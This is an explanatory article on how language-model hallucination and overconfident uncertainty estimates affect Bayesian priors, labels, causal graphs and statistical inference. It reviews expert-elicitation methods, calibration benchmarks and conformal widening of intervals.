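# Hallucination in Scientific Knowledge Elicited from Language Models, and Its Effect on Inference

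## Language models as a source of scientific knowledge

A large language model is a program, trained on a large amount of text, that writes replies to written questions. Researchers now ask these models questions they once asked human specialists, such as how large an effect is likely to be, what causes a disease, which genes are relevant to a trait, whether a comment is hostile, or which paper supports a claim. Some replies are false or refer to things that do not exist, and these are called hallucinations. They can mislead anyone who reads them. When a statistical analysis uses them as input, they can also introduce errors into its estimates and conclusions, where the errors are much harder to spot.

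Elicitation means asking a person or a model for domain knowledge in a form that an analysis can use. The downstream inference is any estimate, test or decision that the analyst then computes using the answer.

### Asking human experts

Elicitation from people is decades older than language models. It is used mainly where hard data are sparse, which is often where difficult policy decisions arise, according to the website of SHELF, the Sheffield Elicitation Framework. SHELF is a package of documents, forms and software for eliciting a probability distribution from a group of experts. In a typical case from health economics, a cancer trial has followed its patients for three years, and a health service must decide whether to pay for the drug. The decision depends on how many patients will be alive after ten years. Nobody has data on that yet, but doctors who have treated similar patients can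 say which figures are plausible.

*TSD 26*, NICE DSU's guidance for British appraisals of new treatments, includes an example protocol that adapts SHELF to this problem. Before any expert gives a number, the organizers put together a dossier of the relevant evidence, train the experts in making probability judgments and run a practice exercise. A draft record form, SHELF's *Eliciting a Distribution for an Extrapolated Survival Proportion*, has a box for each later stage. The facilitator writes down the exact definition of the quantity, the evidence and a plausible range. Each expert then gives an individual judgment. The group looks at all the judgments and tests them against scenarios, and the experts may revise them. The group then discusses the matter, agrees on a range and makes a joint judgment. The facilitator fits a distribution to the joint judgment and shows the group what the distribution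 implies before anyone settles on it.

Participants make individual judgments before the discussion so that one confident speaker does not determine everyone's estimate. The written record lets an outsider trace where the final distribution came from.

*Had enough of experts?* (Selby, Iwashita and colleagues, 2024), which also proposes language models as a substitute for experts, describes several ways to turn expert judgment into a probability distribution. In the roulette method, experts place chips in bins to form a histogram. In the quartile method, they estimate cut points such as the median, which the quantity is equally likely to fall above or below. Other protocols differ mostly in how they combine experts' judgments. Cooke's method pools the experts' distributions and gives more weight to those whose judgments are accurate and informative, while the Delphi method runs several rounds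 with anonymous feedback in between.

All this takes time and money, and prior elicitation remains uncommon in practice. Selby and colleagues blame the difficulty and cost of the interviews, the large number of competing methods and the lack of standard software. They also calculate what good prior knowledge is worth to a consultant with a fixed budget of €1,100. Reaching the required precision takes €1,000 worth of samples, which leaves €100 in profit. If prior knowledge halves the number of samples needed, the profit rises to €600. The calculation leaves out the price of that knowledge. A panel of specialists that costs more than €500 would leave the consultant worse off than before. A query to a language model costs almost nothing, which is a large part of the appeal of using one.

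### Prior, likelihood and posterior

What the experts hand over is usually a prior distribution, or prior for short. It states, before the new data come in, which values of an unknown quantity are plausible and how plausible each one is. The likelihood is the probability of the observed data under each possible value. Multiplying the two gives the posterior, the updated distribution from which a Bayesian analyst draws conclusions. For a quantity $\theta$ and data $D = (x_1, \dots, x_n)$,

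$$p(\theta \mid D) \propto \pi(\theta)\prod_{i=1}^{n} p(x_i \mid \theta),$$

where $\pi(\theta)$ is the prior.

Suppose $\theta$ is the share of patients who get headaches from a new drug, and an expert gives the distribution Beta(2, 8) for it. Beta distributions describe proportions, and this one carries about as much weight as ten observed patients, two of them with headaches. Its mean, the prior center, is 0.2. Its prior scale, or spread around that center, is 0.12 if measured by the standard deviation. A trial then treats 20 patients, and 10 of them report headaches. To update the beta prior, we add the 10 patients with headaches to its first parameter and the 10 without to its second. The posterior is Beta(12, 18), with a mean of 0.4, between the expert's 0.2 and the trial's 0.5.

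Now let the expert answer Beta(200, 800). The center is still 0.2, but the scale has shrunk to 0.013 and the prior weighs as much as a thousand patients. The same trial moves the estimate only to 0.206. In general, for a prior Beta($\alpha$, $\beta$) with center $m$ and an observed share $\bar{x}$ among $n$ patients,

$$\text{posterior mean} = w\,m + (1-w)\,\bar{x}, \qquad w = \frac{\alpha+\beta}{\alpha+\beta+n}.$$

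If the true share is 0.5, the displacement (the distance between the prior center and the truth) is 0.3. When the share observed in the trial equals the true share, the error left in the estimate is $w$ times the displacement, which is 0.1 for the modest prior and 0.29 for the confident one. It would take 2,000 patients to reduce the confident expert's error to 0.1. A wrong center therefore does limited harm as long as the prior reflects how unsure the source is.

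### The model as the expert

Selby and colleagues asked whether a model trained on a large sample of the scientific literature can stand in for the expert. In their procedure, which imitates an interview, the model first writes a short description of a suitable specialist, which becomes part of its instructions. It is also instructed to follow an elicitation protocol and finish with a distribution in a fixed format that a program can read. This instruction is meant to stop the model from hedging, offering computer code or recommending a real expert. It also leaves almost no way to express ignorance except a flat distribution such as Beta(1, 1), under which every share from 0 to 1 is equally plausible. When asked for priors, the model is given none of the data.

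One experiment used language models to repeat an exercise in which Stefan and colleagues had interviewed six psychology researchers about typical effects in their specialties. For the standardized difference between two groups, most models' priors were centered on small effects of 0.2 to 0.25, while GPT-4's was centered on 0.5. Telling a model to play a specialist in one subfield or another made no noticeable difference. For correlations, the models' priors had little in common with the researchers'. Several models produced a "bathtub" shape, with most of the weight at the extremes, which is an odd expectation for correlations in psychology.

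In a second experiment, Selby and colleagues measured the models' confidence on 25 invented tasks about proportions. They used $\alpha + \beta$, the prior effective sample size, which is the number of imaginary patients in the headache example. The Llama models gave cautious priors and the GPT models gave more confident ones. Mistral 7B occasionally gave values of $\alpha$ of 1,000 or more.

The most telling test used weather, because the true values are on record. The models gave priors for December temperature and rainfall in 25 cities, and the researchers counted how many real observations a simple statistical model needed to predict better than the prior. In many cases it needed only two, the minimum for computing a standard deviation, so the prior saved the analyst no data collection.

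Selby and colleagues also had models fill gaps in public datasets from the other values in the same row. Most of the models recovered missing categories less well than the crude method of inserting the most common value, and some of their numerical guesses were far off. Two ordinary statistical methods did better throughout. The gap narrowed when the filled-in data was used to train a classifier, and Llama 2 70B then beat the crude method in four of five subject areas. But when shown a single row without column names, GPT-3.5 correctly named six of 11 datasets and Gemini 1.5 Pro named five, so some good answers may come from memorizing the dataset in training rather than from knowledge of the subject.

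The paper concludes that getting informative priors out of general-purpose models is feasible. The models did return usable distributions, but the evidence that those distributions were right was weak. All the models in these tests are several generations old, so the scores are a poor guide to current systems. A more lasting worry is that the priors differed more from model to model than from task to task. Human experts disagree too, but a SHELF workshop reveals their disagreement, while a researcher who queries only one model doesn't see how its priors differ from those of other models.

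### What the answers look like and where they go

A prior is only one of the things a researcher can ask for. The table gives an invented example of each common form.

| Form of answer | Example | What the analyst does with it |
|---|---|---|
| Number with interval | Mean December temperature in Osaka: 9 °C, 90% interval 7 to 11 | Uses it in place of a measurement |
| Prior distribution | Beta(2, 8) for the share of patients with headaches | Combines it with trial data |
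| Variable weight | For predicting lung cancer: smoking 0.9, shoe size 0.05 | Lets a regression keep some variables more readily than others |
| Causal arrow | Altitude → air temperature | Chooses which variables to adjust for |
| Label | "Hostile", for one comment on a news site | Counts it as a data point |
| Factual claim | The gene BRCA1 takes part in DNA repair | Selects genes for further study |
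| Reference | Author, year, title and journal of a paper on BRCA1 | Cites it in support of a claim |

A causal graph is a diagram whose arrows run from causes to effects. Suppose the true graph has two arrows, smoking → lung disease and smoking → coffee drinking. Suppose also that 10% of smokers and 1% of nonsmokers fall ill, whether or not they drink coffee, and that half of coffee drinkers smoke but only a fifth of other people do. Then 5.5% of coffee drinkers fall ill, against 2.8% of the rest, so coffee seems to double the risk. An analyst who has the graph knows to compare coffee drinkers with others separately among smokers and nonsmokers, and finds no difference. Now suppose a language model reverses the second arrow, to coffee drinking → smoking, while the data stay the same. The graph now shows smoking as a step between coffee and disease, so an analyst estimating coffee's total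 effect should not adjust for smoking, and will report a harm that does not exist.

Analysts usually use the labels in a hypothesis test. The analyst starts from a null hypothesis, typically that two groups do not differ, and computes the p-value, which is the probability of a difference at least as large as the observed one if the null hypothesis were true. By convention, a p-value below 0.05 is statistically significant. Suppose a model labels 30 of 100 comments on one news site as hostile and 18 of 100 on another. A standard test gives a p-value of 0.047, which is significant. If the model had labeled one fewer comment on the first site as hostile, the p-value would have been 0.067. The 5% threshold is meant to limit how often analysts reject a true null hypothesis by chance, but that limit is guaranteed only if the labels are right, or at least if their errors do not favor one group.

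### Four kinds of error

*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis, uses a test question that shows different ways an answer can be wrong. The question is what the higher heating value of coal coke is, meaning the energy released by burning it, in million Btu per short ton. The correct answer is 24.8.

A model that answers 28.0 has stated a false fact. A model that cites a table in a handbook that was never published has invented a source, even if its number is right. A model that reports the lower heating value, a well-documented quantity that leaves out the heat in the water vapor, has correctly answered a different question. The same error occurs in elicitation when an analyst wants a drug's effect on deaths and receives its effect on blood pressure. A model that answers 25.5 and states that it is certain to within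 0.1 has given a close number but the wrong confidence, and misplaced confidence caused most of the harm in the headache example. Analysts can detect this error by checking coverage, the share of stated intervals that contain the true value, over many questions.

The word hallucination normally covers invented sources and false facts. *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* (Suzuki, He and colleagues, 2025) cites two usual definitions: content that is not factual, and content that is nonsensical or unfaithful to a source the model was given. A true answer to a different question is not a hallucination under the first definition, but it is under the formal definition the paper adopts for its own proofs, which counts anything outside a question's set of acceptable answers. Misplaced confidence is usually called miscalibration. For elicitation, it is useful to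 define a hallucination narrowly, as a plausible model statement that is false or has no support in any real source. Miscalibration and answering the wrong question then remain separate errors, which is useful because a fact-checker would pass a true answer to the wrong question.

In *Genesis*, Tiukova, Brunnsåker and colleagues (2024), who are building a robotic laboratory for yeast biology, consider made-up references unacceptable in science but think that hallucinated hypotheses may be useful, because an experiment can test them. This argument holds when the experiment is carried out, but a prior or a label goes directly into the calculation, often without a separate test of whether it is correct.

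### Why models guess, and how often

A language model produces a likely continuation of the text before it, and a likely continuation of a question is an answer. Training could still teach a model to decline when it lacks the knowledge. Jackson and colleagues, following a 2025 analysis by Kalai and colleagues, attribute much of training's failure to do this to the way developers score models. Most benchmarks count only correct answers. If a guess has probability $q$ of being right, guessing earns $q$ points on average and declining earns zero, so a model scores highest by always guessing. If each wrong answer instead loses a point, a guess earns $q - (1-q) = 2q - 1$ points on average, which is positive only when the guess is more likely right than wrong.

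There is also a theoretical argument that hallucination is unavoidable, because for some sets of correct answers, every language model will get infinitely many questions wrong. Suzuki and colleagues accept the theorem but deny that it explains the failures people meet in practice, because an infinite set of questions can still have a tiny probability of coming up. They prove that suitable algorithms and enough good training data can bring the probability of hallucination arbitrarily close to zero. That condition is hard to meet in elicitation, which researchers turn to when published data are thin.

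AA-Omniscience, the test that Jackson and colleagues built, measures how often models guess. In the original design a model works without search or other tools, and its instructions are to answer only if confident. A grading model then sorts each reply as correct, partially correct, incorrect or not attempted. For the coke question, "25" would be partially correct. The hallucination rate is

$$\frac{\text{incorrect}}{\text{incorrect} + \text{partially correct} + \text{not attempted}}.$$

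The rate excludes questions that the model answered correctly. A rate of 50% therefore means that the model gave wrong answers to half of the remaining questions, not that half of its answers are wrong.

The current version of the test has 3,000 questions, according to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking*. In late October 2026, Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) gave hallucination rates of 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon, and 50% each for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at maximum effort. Three weeks later, Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reported 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol, both at maximum effort. GPT-6.2 Astra still ranked second of all models in the share of questions it answered correctly, so knowing more and guessing less are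 evidently separate skills. The rates also do not fall steadily. On the earlier version of the test, Artificial Analysis (2026) had recorded a drop from 92% to 51% with the arrival of GPT-6 Astra. Those two figures are not directly comparable with the newer ones because the update removed questions that had become too easy, according to Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*.

A researcher who receives an answer wants a slightly different figure, the probability that the answer is false, which can be estimated roughly from the published scores. Gemini 4 Carbon answered 58% of the questions correctly. It got 11% of the remaining 42% wrong, or about 5% of the whole test, so around one in 14 of its definite answers was false. Claude Opus 5.5 had a net score of 48 (correct minus incorrect) and gave wrong answers to 50% of the questions it didn't answer correctly, which implies about 65% correct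 and 17% incorrect overall. It answered more questions correctly than Carbon, but around one in five of its definite answers was false.

These questions are designed to be difficult, so the error rate on everyday facts should be lower, and a model that can search the literature may do better still. But every question in the test has one short, exact, published answer, whereas a grader can't check a model's prediction of the likely effect of an untested drug until the trial is over.

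## Numerical estimates and the uncertainty models attach to them

Hobor, Brcic and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs*, asked language models to estimate quantities such as the share of people in Germany who are extremely high in conscientiousness, one of the "Big Five" personality traits. For each quantity, they requested a best estimate $\hat{y}$ and the lower and upper bounds, $l$ and $u$, of a 95% interval. A program searched the model's text reply for these three numbers, and the researchers marked the reply as invalid if the program didn't find them.

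Most invalid replies were refusals or requests for clarification, which is reasonable behavior from a model that doesn't know the answer. But dropping them can distort the measured error, because it changes which questions remain. At its lowest effort setting, DeepSeek-Reasoner often used up its budget on reasoning and returned nothing, so 89% of its replies were invalid. The few valid ones had a median error of 6%, compared with 24% when the model answered every question, probably because it had finished only the easy ones.

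Units are another source of error. In *OpenEstimate*, Renda, Ross and colleagues (2025) let models describe skewed quantities with a lognormal distribution, whose first parameter is the logarithm of the median. They warn models in the prompt that entering 30 for a price of 30 dollars sets the median at about 10 trillion dollars. A simple range check catches an error that large, but not a wrong number that is plausible.

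The bounds a model writes down also differ from the spread of its answers. A model picks its words partly at random, so measuring that spread normally takes many repeated queries. *Eliciting Numerical Predictive Distributions of LLMs Without Autoregression* (Piskorz, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar, 2026) showed that a small program can estimate it from the model's internal state instead. On artificial time series, the program's 95% intervals contained 95 to 96% of the model's own answers. This doesn't show that the answers are accurate, since a model can repeat the same wrong number every time.

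Checking a model's intervals against the truth requires $n$ questions with known answers. If $y_i$ is the answer to question $i$, and $l_i$ and $u_i$ are the model's bounds, coverage is the fraction of the $n$ questions for which $l_i \le y_i \le u_i$. For well-calibrated 95% intervals, it should be close to 95%. Coverage means little without the intervals' widths, $u_i - l_i$, because an interval from 0% to 100% contains every possible percentage but gives the analyst no information.

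### How often the intervals contain the truth

Hobor and colleagues drew 100 questions from each of four datasets: Big Five test results, the American health survey NHANES, country-level health statistics from NCD-RisC, and job data from Glassdoor. They computed most answers themselves for particular subgroups, so that the exact figures were unlikely to appear in any published text. They tested eleven models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. Nine of the models can reason at length before answering, and the researchers varied how much these nine reasoned.

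The models' 95% intervals contained the true value only 9 to 44% of the time, depending on the model and the effort setting. Larger models did better. Claude Opus 4.5 reached 43% coverage with a median error of about 23% of the true value, while the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 reached 10% with a median error of about 90%. Across all the reasoning models, the intervals grew wider with more reasoning effort, but neither accuracy nor coverage improved significantly. GPT-5.2 was a partial exception, since its median error fell from 71% at low effort to 39% at medium, then barely changed.

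The models did worst on health questions from NHANES. Their median prediction was 18.0%, while the median true value was 40.3%, so they treated common conditions as if they were rare. Hobor and colleagues compared the predictions with a naive guess of 50%. The models were closer to the truth on 97.5% of questions where the true value was below 20%, but on only 58% of those where it was above 50%. The 97.5% is weak evidence of skill, because a program that always answered 18% would beat the naive guess on every question in that group.

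Web search made the estimates worse overall. In a small trial with 25 questions per dataset, the answer with search beat the answer without it only 40% of the time. Median error rose by 140% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and by 77% for Gemini 3 Pro. The error fell by about half for GPT-5.2, though on 32 questions that could be chance. Hobor and colleagues suggest that search disrupts models that already know the subject well. Claude Sonnet doesn't fit this explanation well, because its typical percentage error on the full set of questions was larger than GPT-5.2's. Another possible explanation is that models search for an unpublished subgroup figure, find a published figure for a different group, and use that instead.

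The wording of the prompts may explain part of the low coverage. In a survey report, a 95% confidence interval expresses sampling error, which for a share of 24% among 500 respondents is just under four points either way. If a model gives an interval of this kind, the width reflects how precise a survey would be rather than how uncertain the model is about the answer. The experiment did not compare wordings, so this explanation is a guess.

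Language models are also overconfident on questions unrelated to surveys. *LLMs are Overconfident* (Epstein, Winnicki and colleagues, 2025) introduces FermiEval, a test made up of questions that ask only for an order of magnitude, such as how many pennies would cover Pennsylvania (about $10^{13}$). The models' 99% confidence intervals contained the answer about 65% of the time. GPT-4o-mini's coverage was 63% when the prompt asked for 90% intervals, 59% for 95% and 64% for 99%, so asking for higher confidence barely raised coverage.

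To explain this flat line, Epstein and colleagues offer a theory they call the perception tunnel. In this theory, the model answers each query using only a random part of the distribution its knowledge supports. If that part holds 65% of the probability, even an interval covering all of it will contain the answer about 65% of the time, whatever confidence level the prompt specifies. The theory fits the pattern, but nobody has observed the tunnel inside a model. The main tests also used small, cheap models that are now old.

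Newer models do better, but their intervals still contain the answer less often than they should. In *QuantSightBench*, Qin and Andriushchenko (2026) asked 11 models for 90% intervals around 1,000 quantities in the news, such as the size of the 2025 silver deficit, and let them search an archive of earlier articles. Coverage ranged from 61.5% for DeepSeek v3.2 to 79.1% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. It was above 80% for most models when the answer was between 1 and 10, and below 65% for most when the answer exceeded 100,000. Search generally helped here, especially for the weaker models, and reasoning helped in most cases. Naming the 90% level in the prompt, instead of just asking for an interval, raised GPT-5.4's coverage from 68% to 75%.

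Claude Opus 4.5 was tested in both experiments. Its 90% intervals covered up to 73% of the news quantities, but its 95% intervals, which should have covered more, covered 43% of Hobor and colleagues' population statistics. Coverage evidently depends on the kind of question as well as on the model.

It may also help to fix the width of the interval and ask for its probability, rather than the reverse. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) does this with a test called LifeEval, which gives the model a person's sex and an age the person has reached. The model estimates the age at death and gives the probability that the estimate is right to within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years. American life tables supply the true probability. Reasoning models gave an average probability of 53.5% and were right 54.2% of the time. Models without reasoning training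 gave an average of 66.5% and were right 52.8% of the time.

These averages combine overconfidence and underconfidence, which partly cancel out. When a guess had to be within one year of the true value, the models' overall stated confidence was 34%, but only 10% of guesses were that close. On easier versions, the models tended to be underconfident. Life expectancy is also among the best-documented quantities, so good calibration on it is weak evidence of good calibration on quantities nobody has tabulated. Still, the format is easy to try, since an analyst can ask a model how likely an effect is to fall within a range chosen in advance.

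### Widening the intervals

If a model's intervals are always too narrow, an analyst can measure by how much and stretch them. Split conformal prediction does this without any theory of why the model is overconfident. In the version that Hobor and colleagues used, the steps for a 95% interval are:

1. Collect $n$ calibration questions with known answers, and get an estimate and bounds from the model for each.
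2. Divide each error by the width of the model's interval, which gives a score $s_i = |y_i - \hat{y}_i| / (u_i - l_i)$.
3. Sort the scores from smallest to largest and take the one in position $k = \lceil 0.95\,(n+1) \rceil$, where the brackets mean rounding up. This score is the conformal factor $\hat{q}$.
4. For a new question, replace the model's interval with $\hat{y} \pm \hat{q}\,(u - l)$.

Suppose that on one calibration question the model estimated 18% with bounds of 15% and 21%, and the truth was 33%. The error is 15 points and the width is 6, so the score is 2.5. Suppose this score lands in position $k$. The model then answers a new question with 24% and bounds of 22% and 26%. The width is 4 points, and 2.5 times 4 is 10, so the corrected interval runs from 14% to 34%. It is five times as wide as the original because it extends 2.5 times the original width on each side of the estimate.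 Hobor and colleagues found factors of 2 to 5 and describe them as a two- to fivefold expansion, but their formula makes the intervals four to ten times as wide.

The method works if the new question is exchangeable with the calibration questions, meaning that every ordering of them all is equally likely. The new question's score is then equally likely to take any of the $n+1$ places in the combined ranking, so the chance that it is no larger than the score in position $k$ is at least $k/(n+1)$, which is at least 95%.

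This correction brought coverage close to 95% for most combinations of model, effort and dataset, but the calibration sets were small. With 30% of 100 questions set aside, $n$ is at most 30. When $n$ is 30, $k$ is also 30, so the factor is the largest score, and one badly missed question determines the width of every later interval. Hobor and colleagues recommend at least 15 calibration questions, slightly fewer than the 19 needed for the formal guarantee. With 15, even the largest score guarantees coverage of only 15/16, or about 94%.

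Epstein and colleagues used an additive version. Their score is how far the truth falls outside the interval, and they widen every new interval by the same amount at each end. This suits FermiEval, where every answer is a power of ten on one scale. It would not suit a mixture of percentages and salaries, because a correction large enough for the salaries would make the percentage intervals far too wide.

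Wider intervals contain the truth more often, so coverage alone can't show whether the correction is worthwhile. The Winkler score penalizes both width and misses. For a 95% interval, it is the width plus 40 times the distance by which the truth falls outside, and lower is better. If the truth in the worked example is 33%, the original interval scores $4 + 40 \times 7 = 284$ and the corrected one scores 20. If the truth is 25%, the original scores 4 and the corrected one still scores 20. Averaged over FermiEval's three main models, the correction cut the score by 25% for 90% intervals and by 59% for 99% intervals, so the reduction in penalties for misses outweighed the added width.

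The correction matters a great deal if the interval is used as a prior. Treated as a beta distribution, an estimate of 24% with bounds of 22 and 26 carries about as much weight as 1,750 observed patients, enough to outweigh the data in most regressions. The corrected interval carries the weight of about 70 patients but is still centered on 24%. Conformal prediction widens the interval without making the estimate more accurate, and for the common conditions in NHANES the corrected intervals have to be wide enough to include a true value that may be twice the estimate.

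### Does the new question resemble the old ones?

The guarantee applies to average coverage across questions, so it does not extend to an analyst's single hard question. If nine-tenths of the questions are easy and their intervals always contain the truth, coverage on the remaining tenth can be as low as 50% while overall coverage is still 95%.

Researchers can arrange exchangeability in an experiment by shuffling a set of questions and splitting it in two, but the assumption is much harder to believe for a new scientific quantity. Calibration questions must have known answers, which have usually been published, so the model may have seen them or something close to them in training. The analyst needs the model for the new quantity because nobody has measured it. A factor based on familiar questions is therefore likely to be too small. The seed questions that Cooke's method uses to score human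 experts have the same problem.

How often a model's predicted ranges contain the true value may depend on how familiar the material is. In *Algorithmic Blindness in Large Language Models*, Venkatesh, Kurapath and Melkote (2026) asked eight models to predict how well four algorithms for finding causal graphs would perform on 13 datasets. The predicted ranges contained the true average performance 17.7% of the time on nine standard benchmark datasets and 11.7% of the time on four new datasets the researchers generated. All eight models gave narrower ranges for the benchmarks, which the researchers take as a sign of memorization.

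Dataset size confounds this comparison, however. Coverage was 20.3% on the smallest new dataset, better than the benchmark average, and 6.2% on the largest. Claude Opus 4.6, the best of the eight models, did better on the new data than on the benchmarks. The overall gap is therefore weaker evidence of memorization than it appears. Whatever the cause, an analyst's calibration on small networks would not have held for the large ones.

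The shift can also come from the settings under which a model runs. Doula and Mühlhäuser (2026), in *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift*, kept the questions and models fixed and changed only the temperature, which controls how evenly a model spreads its probability over possible answers, and the numerical precision of the computation. On a multiple-choice test with a 90% target, eight small models had 90.2% coverage when the settings matched those used for calibration, and 63.9% on average when they didn't. A researcher who queries a commercial model often can't see these settings or tell when the company changes them.

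Statisticians can correct for a changed mix of questions, for example by giving more weight to the calibration questions most like the new one. *Domain-Shift-Aware Conformal Prediction for Large Language Models* (2025) explains that this reweighting restores the guarantee only if the relation between questions and answers stays the same. For a more general shift, the loss of coverage depends on how far apart the two kinds of question are, which nobody can estimate without the answers to the new ones. *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?* (2026) reports a similar weakness in methods that filter a model's factual claims instead of its numbers. They break down when the calibration claims come from a different source than the claims under test.

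A sensible compromise is to calibrate on results from the same field that appeared after the model's training data ended. QuantSightBench applies this rule to news. This rule removes the advantage of having seen the answer, but a newly measured quantity may still be easier to predict than one that nobody has measured.

### What the estimates are worth

Badly calibrated estimates can still be better than none. Renda and colleagues computed 178 statistics from NHANES, Glassdoor and the investment database PitchBook, such as the average weight of American adults with diabetes and a certain level of mercury in their blood. They asked models for a prior on each statistic and compared its center with an estimate from a few randomly chosen records. The center of a model's prior was about as accurate as an estimate from five records.

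The prior from OpenAI's o4-mini was closer to the truth than an estimate from five records in 74% of the NHANES questions, 51% of the PitchBook questions and 37% of the Glassdoor questions. In all three domains, combining the model's prior with five records beat combining a flat prior with the same records about 70% of the time. With 30 records, the advantage disappeared for NHANES (50%) but rose to 82% for PitchBook. A plausible reason for the difference is that startup funding is so uneven that one giant company can distort even a sample of 30, so a rough idea of the normal range remains useful.

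A win rate ignores the size of the losses. Measured by average error, most of the models did no better than an estimate from five records, and some did much worse. The models' stated uncertainty was a useful guide to their errors in NHANES but not reliably in the other two domains, so an analyst can't simply keep the confident answers. Subtracting a constant bias wouldn't work either, because these priors tended to be too high, while the models Hobor and colleagues tested gave estimates that were far too low for common health conditions. Changing the temperature, the reasoning effort or the elicitation method made no important difference.

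Nafar, Venable and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting Probabilistic Knowledge from Large Language Models for Bayesian Network Parameterization*, provide stronger evidence that elicited probabilities carry real information. A Bayesian network is a graph of linked variables with a table for each variable, which gives its probabilities under every combination of values of the variables that point to it. One entry might be the probability of lung cancer given smoking. The researchers took 80 published networks from fields including medicine and engineering, removed the numbers and asked language models to fill the tables in again. They scored the results by Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two distributions match and grows as they differ:

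$$D = \sum_x p(x)\,\log\frac{p(x)}{q(x)},$$

where $p$ is the published distribution and $q$ the model's. The measure punishes overconfidence heavily, because $D$ becomes very large when $q$ gives almost no probability to something that does happen.

The baseline was a uniform table, which gives every outcome the same probability and did better than random numbers. All the models without extended reasoning beat it, with GPT-4o among the clearest cases. As a control, Nafar and colleagues swapped the variable names at random, so that a question about smoking and cancer might become one about construction time and cancer. The advantage over the uniform table then disappeared, which indicates that the models had been using the content of the questions. The reasoning models o3 and DeepSeek-R1 did worse than their non-reasoning counterparts. Asking about each outcome separately and rescaling the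 answers to sum to one usually worked better than asking for the whole distribution at once. The probabilities the models assigned internally to the outcome words did worse than random numbers.

Nafar and colleagues then used the answers as priors and updated them as in the headache example, by treating each prior as a set of imaginary cases and adding the real ones. Suppose a model estimates the probability of lung cancer among smokers at 0.2, that estimate counts as 10 cases, and the data contain three smokers, none with lung cancer. The data alone give an estimate of 0, a uniform prior of the same weight gives $5/13$, or 0.38, and the model's prior gives $2/13$, or 0.15.

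Across the 80 networks, GPT-4o's priors plus three observations came closer to the published tables than 30 observations did alone. With 10,000 observations, the data alone were best. The priors also improved prediction on nine classification datasets with only ten training examples, raising the average score from 0.63 to 0.70 for one type of network and from 0.69 to 0.72 for another, on a scale where 1 is perfect. But they sometimes lowered scores. On a dataset about puffins, the first type of network scored 1 with the full training data alone and 0.93 when the priors were added.

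The 80 networks are public, and Nafar and colleagues can't rule out that the models saw them in training. The published tables are their authors' best figures, so a close match shows agreement with the literature, but not necessarily with reality. A uniform table represents complete ignorance, whereas an analyst who has read a few papers on the subject starts from a better position.

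## Prior distributions for Bayesian regression

A regression predicts an outcome from several variables, such as a house's price from its floor area, age and distance from the city center. Each variable has a coefficient, which is the change in the predicted outcome when that variable rises by one unit and the others stay the same. Analysts often standardize the variables first, so that one unit is one standard deviation and the coefficients are comparable. In a Bayesian regression, every coefficient has a prior, usually a normal distribution. The priors barely matter with thousands of observations, but they can determine the result with 20. A language model's knowledge could therefore help most when the dataset is small, though its errors could also do the most damage then.

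### A hundred versions of one question

Capstick, Krishnan and Barnaghi (2025), in *AutoElicit*, describe a way to get these priors from a language model. They developed it for medical data, where each labeled case can be slow and expensive to collect. The method has five steps:

1. The researcher writes two short texts. One gives the model a role, and the other names the variables and the outcome.
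2. A language model rephrases each text ten times. Pairing every version of the first with every version of the second gives 100 prompts.
3. In reply to each prompt, the model gives a mean and a standard deviation for every coefficient.
4. For each coefficient, a program mixes the 100 normal distributions into one prior.
5. The program updates this prior with the data.

The mixture for a coefficient $\theta$ is

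$$p(\theta)=\sum_{k=1}^{100}\pi_k\,\mathcal N(\theta\mid\mu_k,\sigma_k^2),$$

where $\mu_k$ and $\sigma_k$ come from reply $k$ and the weights $\pi_k$ are random numbers that sum to one. The spread of the mixture comes partly from the standard deviations in the replies and partly from the differences between the replies. If all 100 replies share a mistake and give it a small standard deviation, the mixture is narrow and in the wrong place.

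Eliciting priors for all six test datasets cost $0.41 with GPT-3.5-turbo and $7.56 with GPT-4-turbo. Capstick and colleagues also ran a small version of DeepSeek-R1 on their own hardware. They compared every elicited prior with a standard normal prior (mean 0, variance 1), which uses no knowledge of the subject.

The most important test used data from a study of dementia care. The data had never been public, so the models can't have memorized them. Sensors recorded the sleep and movements of 78 people at home, and clinicians tested urine samples to label 371 days as positive or negative for a urinary tract infection. Priors from all three models gave more accurate predictions than the standard normal prior at every training size. With an elicited prior, about 15 labels were enough to match the standard normal prior's best accuracy, and the study would have collected those labels 220 days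 earlier.

The 220 days are a reconstruction that assumes every device was in place from the start. But the study added its sleep sensors partway through, and the researchers did not train on the earliest labels.

On each of the four public medical datasets, at least one of the three models gave a better prior than the standard normal, but it wasn't always the same model. DeepSeek's prior was by far the best for thyroid disease but worse than the standard normal for diabetes progression. GPT-4-turbo's thyroid prior was so narrow that new data could hardly correct it, and GPT-3.5-turbo's prior overtook it as the training set grew. For heart disease, GPT-3.5-turbo mostly returned the standard normal prior, which is a reasonable way to represent a lack of knowledge.

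One test of GPT-3.5-turbo used an artificial outcome, $y = 2x_1 - x_2 + x_3$. The model returned accurate priors when the prompt included the full equation. But when the prompt specified only that the relationship was linear, the model still gave means of about 0.5, −0.32 and 0.56 for the three coefficients, with standard deviations of 0.12, 0.08 and 0.14. Nothing in the prompt supported these numbers, so they are hallucinated priors. The first mean is more than 12 of its own standard deviations from the true value of 2, and the resulting predictions were worse than those from the standard normal prior. Rephrasing the prompt produced similar replies, so it did not expose the hallucination.

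### How a wrong center moves the estimate

The damage from a misplaced prior follows from a short calculation. Take one coefficient with true value $\beta$, and suppose the standardized variables are uncorrelated, so that the analyst can treat each coefficient separately. From $n$ observations, the data alone give an estimate $b$ that is right on average and has variance $\sigma^2/n$, where $\sigma^2$ is the noise variance, the part of the outcome's variance that the variables don't explain. The prior has center $m$ and variance $\tau^2$. As in the headache example, the posterior mean is a weighted average:

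$$\hat\beta = w\,m+(1-w)\,b,\qquad w=\frac{\sigma^2}{\sigma^2+n\tau^2}.$$

Let $\delta = m-\beta$, whose size is the displacement. Subtracting $\beta$ from both sides splits the error in two:

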